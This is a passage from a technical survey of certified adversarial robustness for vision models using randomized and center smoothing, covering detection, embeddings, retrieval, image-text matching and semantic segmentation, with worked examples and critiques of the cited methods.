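Lébé and colleagues instead limit how much a detector's layers can amplify a change in their input. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, six attacks with radius 1.0 reduced an ordinary detector's mean AP from 79.8% to between 21% and 35%. The constrained detector's mean AP fell from 76.8% to between 65% and 76%. These results don't guarantee robustness to other attacks, because the part of the network that predicts box coordinates has no such limit. On Pascal VOC, a more varied benchmark, the constraint lowered mean AP without an attack from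 78.7% to 56.6%.

The guarantees differ as follows:

| Method | Model it covers | Perturbations it covers | Scope of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing, Chiang and colleagues | Smoothed detector | All within an l2 radius | 5,000 COCO images |
| Brückner and colleagues | Original detector, adapted for verification | All brightness, contrast or blur changes in a range | 50 images per dataset, one object each |
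| Liu and colleagues | Original detector | At least 98% of random ones | 100 COCO images |

Only median smoothing covers every small l2 change to a scene with several objects. It must run the detector 2,000 times per image, which Lébé and colleagues consider a serious obstacle wherever detection delays are critical.

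## Images, sets and embeddings: outputs with a distance

Median smoothing certifies each edge of a bounding box separately, so its worst case can include boxes that the detector never produces. This problem is much worse for images, which have thousands of coordinates. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing treats the whole output as one object and requires only a distance d between any two outputs, such as the l2 distance between two images or one minus the IoU of two boxes.

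### The smallest ball that holds half of the outputs

Center smoothing looks for the smallest ball (all outputs within a given distance of a center) that holds at least half of the base model's noisy outputs, and uses its center as the smoothed output g(x). Moving an output that lies outside the ball further away does not change g(x). The method therefore tolerates outliers and, unlike averaging, does not need bounded outputs.

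For the certificate, let R be a radius for which the ball around g(x) holds more than half of the noisy outputs at every input within distance ε of x. The theorem states that g(x′) is then at most 2R from g(x) for every such input x′. The proof compares two balls:

1. The smallest ball at x′ has its center at g(x′) and holds at least half of the noisy outputs there. Call its radius r′.
2. The ball of radius R around g(x) holds more than half of the same outputs. Since r′ is the smallest possible radius, r′ ≤ R.
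3. The two shares add up to more than 1, so at least one output y lies in both balls.
4. By the triangle inequality, the distance from g(x) to g(x′) is at most the distance from g(x) to y plus the distance from y to g(x′). This is at most R + r′, and so at most 2R.

The shift bound sets the share of outputs at x that the ball must contain, and this determines R. Other kinds of noise also work if they have a similar bound on how far an event's probability can fall. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* suggests using this to certify image reconstruction against an attacker who controls a small patch of the input.

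### Finding the center from samples

For some distances, finding the smallest ball is an NP-complete problem, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Kumar and Goldstein therefore consider only the sampled outputs as possible centers:

1. Run the base model on n noisy copies of the input. For each output, compute the median distance to all n outputs, and keep the output z with the smallest median.
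2. Draw n fresh outputs and check that the ball around z still holds almost half of them. If it does not, abstain.
3. To certify z, draw another m outputs and measure their distances from z.
4. Take a high quantile of these distances as R, and report 3R as the output bound.

The factor rises from 2 to 3 because z may not be the best center. If the smallest ball has radius r, any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any of them covers all the others. The ball around z therefore needs a radius of at most 2r to hold half of the sample. The last step of the proof then gives R + 2R. For the l2 distance, better algorithms can bring the factor close to 2, but the experiments used the simple version.

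The certificate needs a margin, Δ, to allow for sampling error, and Kumar and Goldstein usually set it to 0.05. The ball around z must still contain 55% of the outputs under attack, so that it overlaps a ball at x′ that holds only 45%. With this margin, the certificate covers the output the system actually computes, whereas the percentile lemma covers only the exact median.

With n = 10,000, the procedure abstains if fewer than about 47% of the fresh outputs fall inside the ball. This should be rare even under attack, because the ball contained half of the first batch. Abstention is therefore a poor indicator of whether the outputs agree. If they are scattered, the procedure still returns an output, but the ball is large and the certificate is weak.

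To keep 55% of the outputs after the input moves by ε, the ball must first hold a share

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε/σ).

The quantile that the algorithm uses is q = p + √(ln(1/α₂)/(2m)), where α₂ is the chance that the estimated radius is too small. With α₂ = 0.005, the values are:

| ε/σ | Share p the ball must hold | Quantile q with 10,000 samples | Quantile q with 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
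| 1 | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| 1.5 | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.9995 | 0.985 |
| 2.2 | 0.990 | above 1, no certificate | 0.992 |

With 10,000 samples, the certificate at ε = 2σ depends on the fifth-largest distance. Five outliers can therefore make the certificate useless even though they don't affect the prediction.

Part of this sensitivity is avoidable, because the correction comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all quantiles at once, while the certificate needs only one. At ε = 2σ, the binomial formula from median smoothing would give a quantile of about 0.987 instead of 0.9995.

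The output at x′ also comes from a random sample, which has its own failure probability of 0.5%, so the certificate's total failure probability is 1%.

### How loose the factor of three is

When a linear base model outputs a single number and its noisy outputs have standard deviation s, a perturbation of size ε = σ can move the smoothed output by at most s. Median smoothing certifies this limit, while center smoothing certifies a bound of about 4.5s, even when the probabilities are known exactly. At ε = 2σ, the true limit is 2s and center smoothing certifies about 7.2s.

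For bounding boxes, the factor of 3 can cancel the benefit of treating the box as a whole. This happens with the detector that always draws a box 100 pixels wide but may misplace it sideways. If the required share of boxes is off by at most 5 pixels, each has an IoU of at least 0.90 with the central box, so R is 0.095. Tripling R gives a guaranteed IoU of only 0.71, whereas separate bounds on the left and right edges would guarantee 0.90. If the boxes are off by up to 30 pixels, R is 0.46 and 3R is more than 1, so the certificate guarantees no overlap, while the separate bounds still guarantee an IoU of 0.40.

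Center smoothing avoids the blur that averaging causes in images, but it can leave the noise in because it has to return one of the base model's noisy outputs. If the base model returns its input unchanged, each noisy output for a 784-pixel image lies about 28σ from the clean image and about 40σ from any other noisy output. The ideal center is the clean image, which an attack with ε = σ moves by only σ, but the algorithm's certificate is about 120σ. Center smoothing works well on images only if the base model removes most of the noise itself.

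### Distances that break the usual rules

The proof requires only that the distance be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. It therefore also works for a pseudometric, which allows two different outputs to have distance zero.

Total variation distance, for example, adds up how much the difference between two images changes from each pixel to its neighbors. If one image is uniformly brighter than the other, the difference is the same everywhere and the distance is zero. A certificate in this distance therefore limits changes in edges and texture but allows any uniform change in brightness.

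The triangle inequality may hold only up to a factor γ, so that d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)). The ideal bound then rises from 2R to 2γR. The factor enters the sampled bound twice, because two outputs in a ball of radius r may now be 2γr apart, and the final bound becomes γ(1 + 2γ)R.

Squared distances have γ = 2, which makes the bound 10R. One example is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that sums the weighted squared differences between the features a neural network extracts from two images. Taking the square root first gives a slightly tighter bound. The root of LPIPS is an ordinary distance between features, so center smoothing bounds it by 3√R, and squaring this gives a bound of 9R on LPIPS.

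One minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors is also half the squared Euclidean distance between them once they are scaled to unit length. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) used this measure to test center smoothing on saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's output. On handwritten digits, with ε = σ, the bound rose from 1.21 at ε = 0.1 to 2.00 at ε = 0.5. The measure cannot exceed 2, and Wang and Kong consider only values up to 1, so none of these bounds limits the attack in their setting.

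They propose averaging the maps over uniform noise instead, but their proof has a gap. It assumes the worst change is perpendicular to the original map, but a change that also points slightly backward turns the map further. If the change is half as long as the map, their formula guarantees a cosine of at least 0.894 between the original and changed maps, but the true minimum is 0.866.

### Faces, generated images and reconstructions

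Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on 50 inputs per setting and reported the median output bound. Each input took one to three minutes. The smoothing error, which is the distance between the base model's output and the smoothed output when there is no attack, stayed well below the output bound throughout.

The clearest result is for MTCNN, a pretrained face detector, on celebrity photographs from CelebA. For input radii from 0.1 to 0.5 with ε = 2σ, the median bound on the IoU distance stayed below 0.2, so in the median case the attacked box and the original smoothed box have an IoU of at least 80%. For a box 100 pixels wide, this allows a sideways shift of about 11 pixels.

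A bound of 0.2 means that R was below 0.067. Nearly all the noisy boxes therefore overlapped the central one by more than 93%, so the detector was already very stable under noise. Because 80% is a median, up to half of the images may have a weaker guarantee. Kumar and Goldstein count a missing box as zero overlap, so missing the face in five of the 10,000 noisy copies leaves an image without a useful certificate at this ratio. The certificate also covers only the location of the face, so a system that then identifies the person could still fail.

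The second test used BigGAN, which generates a 128 × 128 image from a list of 128 numbers called a latent vector. The attacker changes the latent vector, and the certificate bounds the LPIPS distance between the two generated images. The input radius ran from 0.01 to 0.05, with ε equal to σ or 1.5σ. The output bound grew faster with the radius than in the other tests, as expected from the factor of 10.

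This certificate seems to have little practical value. If the entries of the latent vector follow a standard normal distribution, a typical vector has length 11, and the largest certified perturbation is less than half a percent of that. Kumar and Goldstein attribute the small radii to the low dimension of the input. An attacker who can edit the latent vector could probably make a much larger change.

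The third group of tests covered networks that compress an image to 256 numbers and restore it, and networks that reconstruct an image from 256 measurements. The attacker of a reconstruction network changes the measurements, as an attack on a medical scanner might. The images were MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the input radius went up to 1.0, and the output distance was total variation. Training the networks on noisy images reduced the smoothing error and improved the certificate, but networks trained without noise still received non-trivial bounds.

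It is hard to tell whether these bounds are small enough to be useful. Kumar and Goldstein compare them with the largest possible distance, which they give as 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10. The correct maxima are twice as large, because the difference between two images can change from −1 to 1 between neighboring pixels. Neither figure is a helpful comparison, since only checkerboard patterns reach the maximum. For a medical scan, it would be more relevant to compare the bounds with the change needed to hide a tumor. Even then, a sum over the whole image does not distinguish changes spread thinly from changes concentrated in one spot.

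Later research on reconstruction has mostly used other approaches. *SMUG* (2023), an early paper on the MRI method that averages a denoiser's output, still called it unclear whether randomized smoothing makes image reconstructors more robust. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) studies jittering, which trains networks on measurements with added noise. It contrasts jittering, which changes only the training, with randomized smoothing, which builds a new model around a fixed network.

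### From an embedding to the nearest class

An embedding is usually an intermediate result. A system compares it with stored embeddings and returns the closest match, so an attack matters only if it changes that match. The stored embeddings divide the space into regions, one for each possible answer, and the answer stays the same as long as the attacked embedding is in the same region as the original.

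*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* applies this to few-shot classifiers. The average embedding of a class's one or five labeled images serves as its prototype, and a new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. If g(x) is now the averaged embedding, c₁ the nearest prototype and c₂ a rival, the distance from g(x) to the boundary between them is

(‖c₂ − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

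For embeddings of length 1, the certified radius is about 1.25σ times the distance from g(x) to the decision boundary. If g(x) is 0.6 from prototype c₁ and 0.9 from prototype c₂, and the prototypes are 0.8 apart, then the boundary is 0.28 away and the radius is 0.35σ.

The paper's formula squares the length in the denominator, which overstates the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart. In the example it would give 0.44σ. The formula also uses only the second-closest prototype, but the nearest boundary may be with another class. A third prototype that is 0.95 from g(x) and 1.5 from c₁ would have a boundary with c₁ only 0.18 from g(x). A sound certificate needs the smallest boundary distance over all the other prototypes.

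Random sampling error in the estimated embedding increases its average squared distance from a prototype. The paper removes this bias by computing two estimates from separate noisy copies, subtracting the prototype from each and taking the inner product of the two differences. Because the errors in the two estimates are independent, they don't change the result on average.

The tests used 500 images from each of three datasets, one of bird photographs and two of everyday objects, with σ = 1. The procedure draws samples until the confidence interval for the nearest prototype no longer overlaps the others, and abstains if it still overlaps after 500,000 samples. It abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of the images. The certificate covers changes to the new image, but not changes to the labeled examples.

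### Certified image retrieval

Image search compares a query with a gallery that may contain many images of each class. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, certify that the closest match stays in the correct class. They define the margin as the distance from the query to the nearest gallery image of a wrong class, minus the distance to the nearest one of the correct class. If an attack moves the query's embedding by less than half the margin, its distance to each gallery image changes by less than half the margin, so the nearest image of the correct class stays closer than any image of a wrong class. The search may return a different image, but it will be from the correct class.

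For averaged embeddings of length at most 1, a margin of M gives the certified radius

2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + M/8).

A margin of 0.4 gives a certified radius of 0.25σ. The margin cannot exceed 2, so the radius cannot exceed 1.35σ, however stable the embedding is. This limit exists because the bound on an averaged embedding does not depend on how concentrated the embeddings are under noise.

The main experiment was a search over photographs of online products, using embeddings of 128 numbers and 100,000 noisy copies per image. At 99% confidence, the sampling correction subtracts 0.068 from the margin, which caused about 4% of the images to lose their certificates. With 10,000 copies, the correction is 0.22, and 14% of the images lost their certificates.

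Smoothing each image takes about three minutes on one graphics card. Wu and colleagues smooth the gallery as well as the query, so preparing 10,000 gallery images would take about three weeks. But the proof works for any fixed gallery embeddings, so a system could leave the gallery unsmoothed if its searches remained accurate. The margin also depends on the query's true class, which is unknown in a real search. Using the returned image's class instead would certify that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

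### Matching images with text

Models such as CLIP place images and captions in the same embedding space, where a high cosine similarity indicates a good match. *Feature-Space Smoothing* bounds the cosine similarity between the smoothed embedding under attack and the base encoder's embedding of the clean image. This bound benefits from concentration.

The main measure in its experiments is the largest input radius at which this cosine is certain to stay above 0.5. The encoders were not trained on noisy images, so the paper adds a denoiser in front of each and a small correction network behind it. Both are trained for the purpose, while the encoder stays unchanged. The results for σ = 0.5 were:

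| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius with added networks | Certified at radius 0.25 | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

The last two columns are for the encoders with the added networks. These networks were trained on images from the same 50 ImageNet classes as the 2,500 test images, so the gains may be smaller on images of other subjects.

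Attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow. At radius 2, which is larger than any certified radius, the stronger of two attacks left the cosine similarity above 0.5 for 98% of the images with CLIP, 97% with SigLIP 2 and only 30% with EVA-CLIP. The certificates for CLIP and SigLIP 2 may therefore be very conservative, although a better attack could narrow the gap.

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is far too much to guarantee the same caption. Let a be the image's cosine with its best caption, b its cosine with a rival and ρ the cosine between the two captions. The best caption stays ahead of the rival as long as the cosine between the clean and attacked image embeddings is above

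√(1 − (a − b)²/(2(1 − ρ))).

The highest of these thresholds over all rival captions determines the certified radius. For a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and ρ = 0.7, the threshold is 0.998, which allows the embedding to turn by less than 4 degrees. The image could receive a certificate only if the average cosine under noise exceeded 0.998.

If the rival is less similar, with a = 0.35, b = 0.15 and ρ = 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.986. An encoder with an average cosine of 0.99 would then have a certified radius of 0.13σ. The same encoder's cosine stays above 0.5 within a radius of 1.9σ, which is almost 15 times as large.

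## Labeling every pixel: semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation predicts discrete labels, as classification does, but it predicts one for every pixel. In Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, each photograph has 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million, and the network assigns each to one of 19 classes. Labeling a single pixel is an ordinary classification problem, so the certificate for classifiers applies directly, but it is hard to combine 2.1 million such certificates into one statement about the image. Center smoothing could avoid combining them by bounding the IoU distance between whole masks, but that single bound would not show which pixels are safe.

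### Why the direct methods fail

Fischer and colleagues first considered two ways to apply the classifier method unchanged. One treats the whole label map as a single class, which fails even when every pixel is very stable. If each pixel independently kept its label with probability 0.999999, the whole map would stay intact in only 12% of the noisy copies.

The other method certifies every pixel separately and uses the smallest radius for the whole image, so a single bad pixel can lower the result. If the network labels a pixel at the edge of a car as "car" in 52% of the noisy copies and as "road" in the rest, the radius for the whole image falls to 0.05σ. If the procedure abstains on that pixel, it also has to abstain on the whole image.

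Segmentation is hard to certify because some pixels are unstable and because many pixels are tested at once. Dividing the failure probability α by the number of pixels limits the chance of any false certificate to α, but each pixel then needs stronger evidence to be certified.

Fischer and colleagues simulated the first obstacle with 100 labels. Of these, 99 had the same small error rate and one had five times that rate. Treating the labels as a single class failed almost as soon as there were any errors. When the 99 labels each have an error rate of 1%, all 100 are right at once only 35% of the time. Taking the smallest radius kept working at higher error rates, until the samples were no longer enough to show that the worst label was right more than half the time.

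### SegCertify: a threshold for every pixel

Their own algorithm, SegCertify, can abstain on individual pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1, and the smoothed model labels a pixel only if one class has a probability above τ under the noise. By the shift bound, that class still has a probability above one half at every input within

ε = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

Every labeled pixel gets this same radius, whether it is very stable or barely clears the threshold. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

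The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies (10 in the image experiments) and note the most common label for each pixel.
2. Run it on n fresh copies and count how often each pixel gets that label.
3. Compute a p-value for each pixel. This is the probability of a count at least that high if the label's true probability were only τ.
4. Use a correction for multiple tests to decide which pixels pass, and abstain on the rest.

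All the pixels share the same noisy copies of the image, so the extra pixels in a larger image don't need separate runs. With probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee holds for all the labeled pixels at once.

Fischer and colleagues' proof rules out a switch to a different class under attack, but it doesn't rule out abstention. Their statement that the thresholded model returns the same labels on the attacked image is therefore slightly too strong. An attack can push a label's probability from just above τ to just above one half, and the model would then abstain on that pixel. For τ = 0.75, a label needs a probability above 0.91 on the clean image to be sure of staying above the threshold under attack.

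### What 2.1 million tests cost

Under the Bonferroni correction, a pixel passes only if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels. For a Cityscapes image with α = 0.001, this limit is about one in 2.1 billion. If a pixel gets the same label in all n samples, its p-value is τⁿ. At τ = 0.75, the p-value drops below the limit after 75 samples, whereas a pixel tested alone would need 25.

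| Threshold τ | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Agreeing samples needed, one pixel | Agreeing samples needed, 2.1 million pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 66 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 688 | 2,136 |

The required number of samples grows with the logarithm of N, so the correction triples it instead of multiplying it by millions. The threshold τ has a larger effect. When Fischer and colleagues raised τ with 300 samples, certified accuracy fell slowly up to 0.92 and then collapsed. It collapsed because, by the formula, a pixel cannot pass above τ = 0.931 even if it gets the same label in all 300 samples.

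Pixels that sometimes change their label need more samples. With 100 samples and τ = 0.75, the procedure abstains unless a pixel gets the same label at least 98 times. If the label's true probability is 95%, this happens only 12% of the time, so the procedure abstains on many pixels whose label probability is well above τ. With 1,000 samples, about 83% agreement would be enough.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and never certifies fewer pixels. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. With 100 samples, a pixel that agrees 97 times can pass once about 77% of pixels have passed, and one that agrees 96 times can pass once 97% have. On Cityscapes, Holm reduced abstentions by at most 0.3 percentage points in all but one setting, where the reduction was 1.7 points. It adds only a tenth of a second,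 so there is little reason not to use it.

A user who can accept some false certificates in each image can relax the test further. If up to 1% of the pixels may be falsely certified, 41 agreeing samples would be enough instead of 75.

### Results on photographs and point clouds

Fischer and colleagues trained HRNet, a segmentation network, on images with noise of σ = 0.25. They tested it on 100 images from Cityscapes and 100 from Pascal Context, a collection of everyday photographs with 59 classes. Certified accuracy is measured here as a share of pixels rather than images. The first four rows use τ = 0.75 and 100 samples, and the last uses τ = 0.95 and 500 samples.

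| Image size | σ | Radius | Cityscapes: accuracy / abstentions | Seconds | Pascal Context: accuracy / abstentions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% / 11% | 93 | 55% / 22% | 19 |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% / 40% | 92 | 17% / 41% | 18 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% / 6% | 76 | 48% / 9% | 16 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% / 10% | 76 | 36% / 21% | 16 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.82 | 82% / 16% | 229 | 30% / 44% | 38 |

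"Half" means the network processes the image at half its width and height, and the program then scales the result back up. Certification is always done at full size. Shrinking the image removes much of the noise, and at σ = 0.5 it raises certified accuracy on Cityscapes from 34% to 86%. Averaging each block of four pixels would halve the noise to 0.25, the level used in training.

Without smoothing, the same network labels 91% of Cityscapes pixels correctly at full size, so certification lowers accuracy by only three percentage points. Most of the abstentions fall on pixels that the network would have labeled wrongly or that the benchmark ignores. Training on noise instead of clean images lowers accuracy more, from 97% to 91%, and lowers the average IoU across the classes from 0.81 to 0.57. The IoU falls more because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, whereas accuracy depends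 mostly on large areas.

The certified perturbations are very small for images of this size. Within a radius of 0.17, an attacker can change one color value by 43 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 1,850 of the image's 6.3 million color values by one level each. Still, in an example that Fischer and colleagues picked by hand, an attack of size 0.16 badly distorted an unprotected network's segmentation of a street scene.

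A single run of the network takes about half a second, while smoothing at full size takes 93 seconds, almost 180 times as long. About 30 of those seconds go into computing p-values, a step that better code could shorten. Running the network at six scales and averaging the results took 17 minutes per image and gave the same certified accuracy of 88%.

ShapeNet, the third benchmark, consists of three-dimensional models of objects. The network receives 2,048 points from an object's surface and assigns each to a part, such as the leg of a chair. The attacker may move the points. Distances are scaled so that the object's farthest point is 1 unit from its center. A radius of 0.34 lets the attacker move one point by a third of a unit, or every point by less than 0.01 units.

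An unprotected network labeled 91% of the points correctly, and one trained with noise of σ = 0.5 labeled 78% correctly. At the same noise level, SegCertify certified 67% correctly at radius 0.34, abstained on 21%, and took 55 seconds per object. At radius 0.82, it certified 53% and abstained on 41%, and the 10,000 samples took more than eight minutes. Fischer and colleagues explain that this task is harder than labeling photographs because noise can move a point onto a different part of the object, so a change of label may be correct.

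They also replaced the Gaussian noise with random rotations and report 69% certified accuracy for rotations of up to about 5 degrees. The underlying theorem requires the angles of successive rotations to add up. The angles generally don't add up for rotations about different axes, so the proof does not apply exactly.

### A coarser label instead of no label

SegCertify treats a pixel that alternates between "car" and "truck" the same as one that alternates between "car" and "sky", although the first is clearly a vehicle. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) arrange the classes in a tree, in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle", and label each pixel at a suitable level.

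AdaptiveCertify averages the network's class scores over the first batch of noisy copies. If a pixel's top two scores are far apart, the pixel keeps its fine label. The closer they are, the coarser the level of the class hierarchy the algorithm chooses. The algorithm then draws fresh samples, replaces each predicted class with the group that contains it at the chosen level, and runs the same tests as SegCertify. It needs the class scores, while SegCertify needs only the labels.

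For given samples, grouping can only raise a label's count, so this method never abstains more often than SegCertify. The radius stays the same. An attacked pixel may get a label from a different level, because the algorithm chooses levels from each image's own samples, but the new label cannot contradict the certified one if the estimates are right. Under attack, a pixel certified as "vehicle" is still classified as some kind of vehicle in more than half of the noisy copies, and any label the model returns must also cover more than half. The two labels must therefore overlap, which in a tree means one contains the other. The pixel might become "car" or "dynamic obstacle", but not "sky".

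Plain certified accuracy would reward a model that gave every pixel the coarsest possible label. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correct certified pixel as

1 − log G / log C,

where C is the number of fine classes and G the number that the label covers. They call the average over all pixels Certified Information Gain. A fine label scores 1. With 19 classes, a label that covers two of them scores 0.76, and one that covers six scores 0.39. Wrong labels and abstentions score 0.

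The comparison covered 100 images from each of four datasets. ACDC contains street scenes in adverse conditions, and COCO-Stuff has 171 classes.

| Dataset | Abstentions, SegCertify | Abstentions, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
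| COCO-Stuff | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Abstentions fall by a fifth to a third, but information gain rises by only one or two points. This is because many of the newly certified pixels count for only partial credit, and some that SegCertify would have certified as "car" are now certified only as "vehicle". Anani and colleagues chose the cutoffs for the levels by searching for the highest information gain, so other settings would probably do slightly worse.

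The method helps most where predictions are least certain. On Cityscapes, abstentions fell from 19.3% to 13.7% at the boundaries between objects and from 5.1% to 3.7% elsewhere. In a separate test with σ = 0.5, they fell from 26% to 15%. Whether a coarse label is useful depends on the task. Deciding whether a car should brake, for example, may not require distinguishing a bus from a truck.

### Adding a diffusion denoiser

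*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) placed a pretrained diffusion model in front of the segmentation network, as Carlini and colleagues had done for classifiers. This greatly helps networks trained only on clean images. On half-size Cityscapes images, it raised an ordinary HRNet's certified accuracy from 48% to 74% at σ = 0.25 and from 19% to 60% at σ = 0.5.

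They also claim a broader average gain of 21 percentage points over SegCertify. For this comparison, they paired the denoiser with a vision transformer, a newer and stronger network, and ran SegCertify at full image size. SegCertify's network had also trained only on noise of σ = 0.25, although the tests went up to σ = 1. SegCertify does much better on half-size images, and with a higher threshold it can reach a large radius with less noise. The next table compares its published half-size results with those for the denoiser and transformer. Each cell gives the radius, the certified accuracy and, in brackets, the abstentions.

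| Dataset | SegCertify at half size | Denoiser and transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17: 88% (6%) | 0.17: 77% (24%) |
| Cityscapes | 0.34: 86% (10%) | 0.34: 65% (36%) |
| Cityscapes | 0.82: 82% (16%) | 0.67: 47% (53%) |
| Pascal Context | 0.17: 48% (9%) | 0.17: 67% (28%) |
| Pascal Context | 0.42: 47% (21%) | 0.34: 54% (40%) |
| Pascal Context | 0.82: 30% (44%) | 0.67: 28% (62%) |

On Cityscapes, the older method performs better at every radius, although it uses more samples at the largest one. On Pascal Context, the newer method has a clear advantage only at the smallest radius, and part of that advantage comes from the stronger network. The denoiser's main benefit is that it works with networks that were not trained on noise.

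Resolution probably accounts for much of the shortfall on Cityscapes. The diffusion model accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels, so a Cityscapes photograph loses 31 of every 32 pixels before it reaches the network. Adding the denoiser to a network already trained on noise of σ = 0.25 reduced certified accuracy at that noise level from 88% to 70%.

Laousy and colleagues also tested whether the diffusion model should predict the clean image in one step or remove the noise gradually over as many as 258 steps. One step was faster and gave a higher certified accuracy, 65% against 52% on Cityscapes at σ = 0.5. Over many steps, the model starts to generate a plausible image instead of recovering the original. In one example, a flower pot and a person reading disappeared, so no segmentation network could have labeled them.

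### Medical images

In a second 2023 paper, *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and colonoscopy images. The diffusion model had never trained on medical images. They measured the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

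The table gives the certified scores on one X-ray collection for ResUNet++, the best of three networks, with τ = 0.75 and 100 samples.

| σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

Without noise or certification, the network scored 0.97 for the lungs, 0.94 for the heart and 0.93 for the clavicles. The scores for the large organs therefore fall only slightly, even under heavy noise, while the thin clavicles are almost entirely lost. Small structures have a larger share of their pixels near an edge, where noise and denoising blur the image most. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where the structure of interest may be a small tumor.

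SegCertify did slightly better at σ = 0.25, scoring 0.83 for the clavicles. At σ = 1, its scores fell to 0.07 or below for all three structures. Its network had again been trained only at σ = 0.25, so we can infer little from this drop about how well SegCertify would do if trained at the matching noise level. On skin lesions, the method with the denoiser scored 0.85, 0.83 and 0.77 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.79, 0.41 and 0 for SegCertify.

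The result also depends on the segmentation network. On another set of lung X-rays, ResUNet++ with the denoiser scored 0.90 at σ = 1, while an older network, DeepLabV2, fell from 0.80 at σ = 0.25 to 0.04.

### Certifying which pixels mattered

SegCertify can also certify maps of the pixels that drove a classifier's decision. Attribution methods produce these maps by giving each pixel a score. An attacker can often change the scores drastically without changing the decision. Wang and Kong bounded the change in the map as a whole, but their bound doesn't show which parts of the map are reliable.

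*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* classes the pixels with the top K% of scores as "important" and the rest as "not important", then uses SegCertify to certify each pixel's class. A pixel certified as important stays among the top K% in most noisy copies, whatever the attacker does within the radius. Repeating this for several values of K gives a ranked map. In a picture of a fish, one method's certified pixels were around the eye at K = 5% and spread over the whole body at K = 50%.

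The experiments compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images and a radius of 0.10. They measured the share of pixels that were certified. To check whether the maps highlight the right region, one test joined four images of different classes into a grid and counted the certified important pixels that lay in the image of the target class. Another test deleted the certified pixels and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell.

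These extra tests matter because a map can be stable without being informative. Two gradient-based methods had very high certification rates when applied to the last layer of a ResNet-18 network. But they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, and the pixels they marked as important were no better placed than random ones. The same methods often pointed to the right image when applied to the input pixels, but almost none of the pixels in their maps could be certified.

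RISE and LRP struck the best balance. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes, while LRP traces the output back through the network layer by layer. The share of certified pixels can be misleading in such comparisons because it includes pixels certified as unimportant, which can make up most of an image at K = 5%.

### Random perturbations are not attacks

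*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports far fewer uncertified pixels than any smoothing method. Its guarantee applies to the base model itself, so the deployed system needs no added noise. The method applies conformal inference to random perturbations within the radius to find a region that contains nearly all the outputs, much as Liu and colleagues did for object detectors. The region gives a range for every class score at every pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest score for its predicted class is above the highest score for every other class.

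A plain box around the outputs can be too loose, so Hashemi and colleagues also build a tighter region from combinations of sampled outputs and enlarge it to cover the remaining error. They got about the same result with both on Cityscapes, so they used the box for the comparison. The table shows the percentage of pixels without a certificate, averaged over 200 images. The figures for the smoothing methods come from Anani and colleagues.

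| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The conformal method guarantees, with 99.7% confidence, that at least 99% of random perturbations leave the labels of all the certified pixels unchanged. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ, but they compare the percentages directly.

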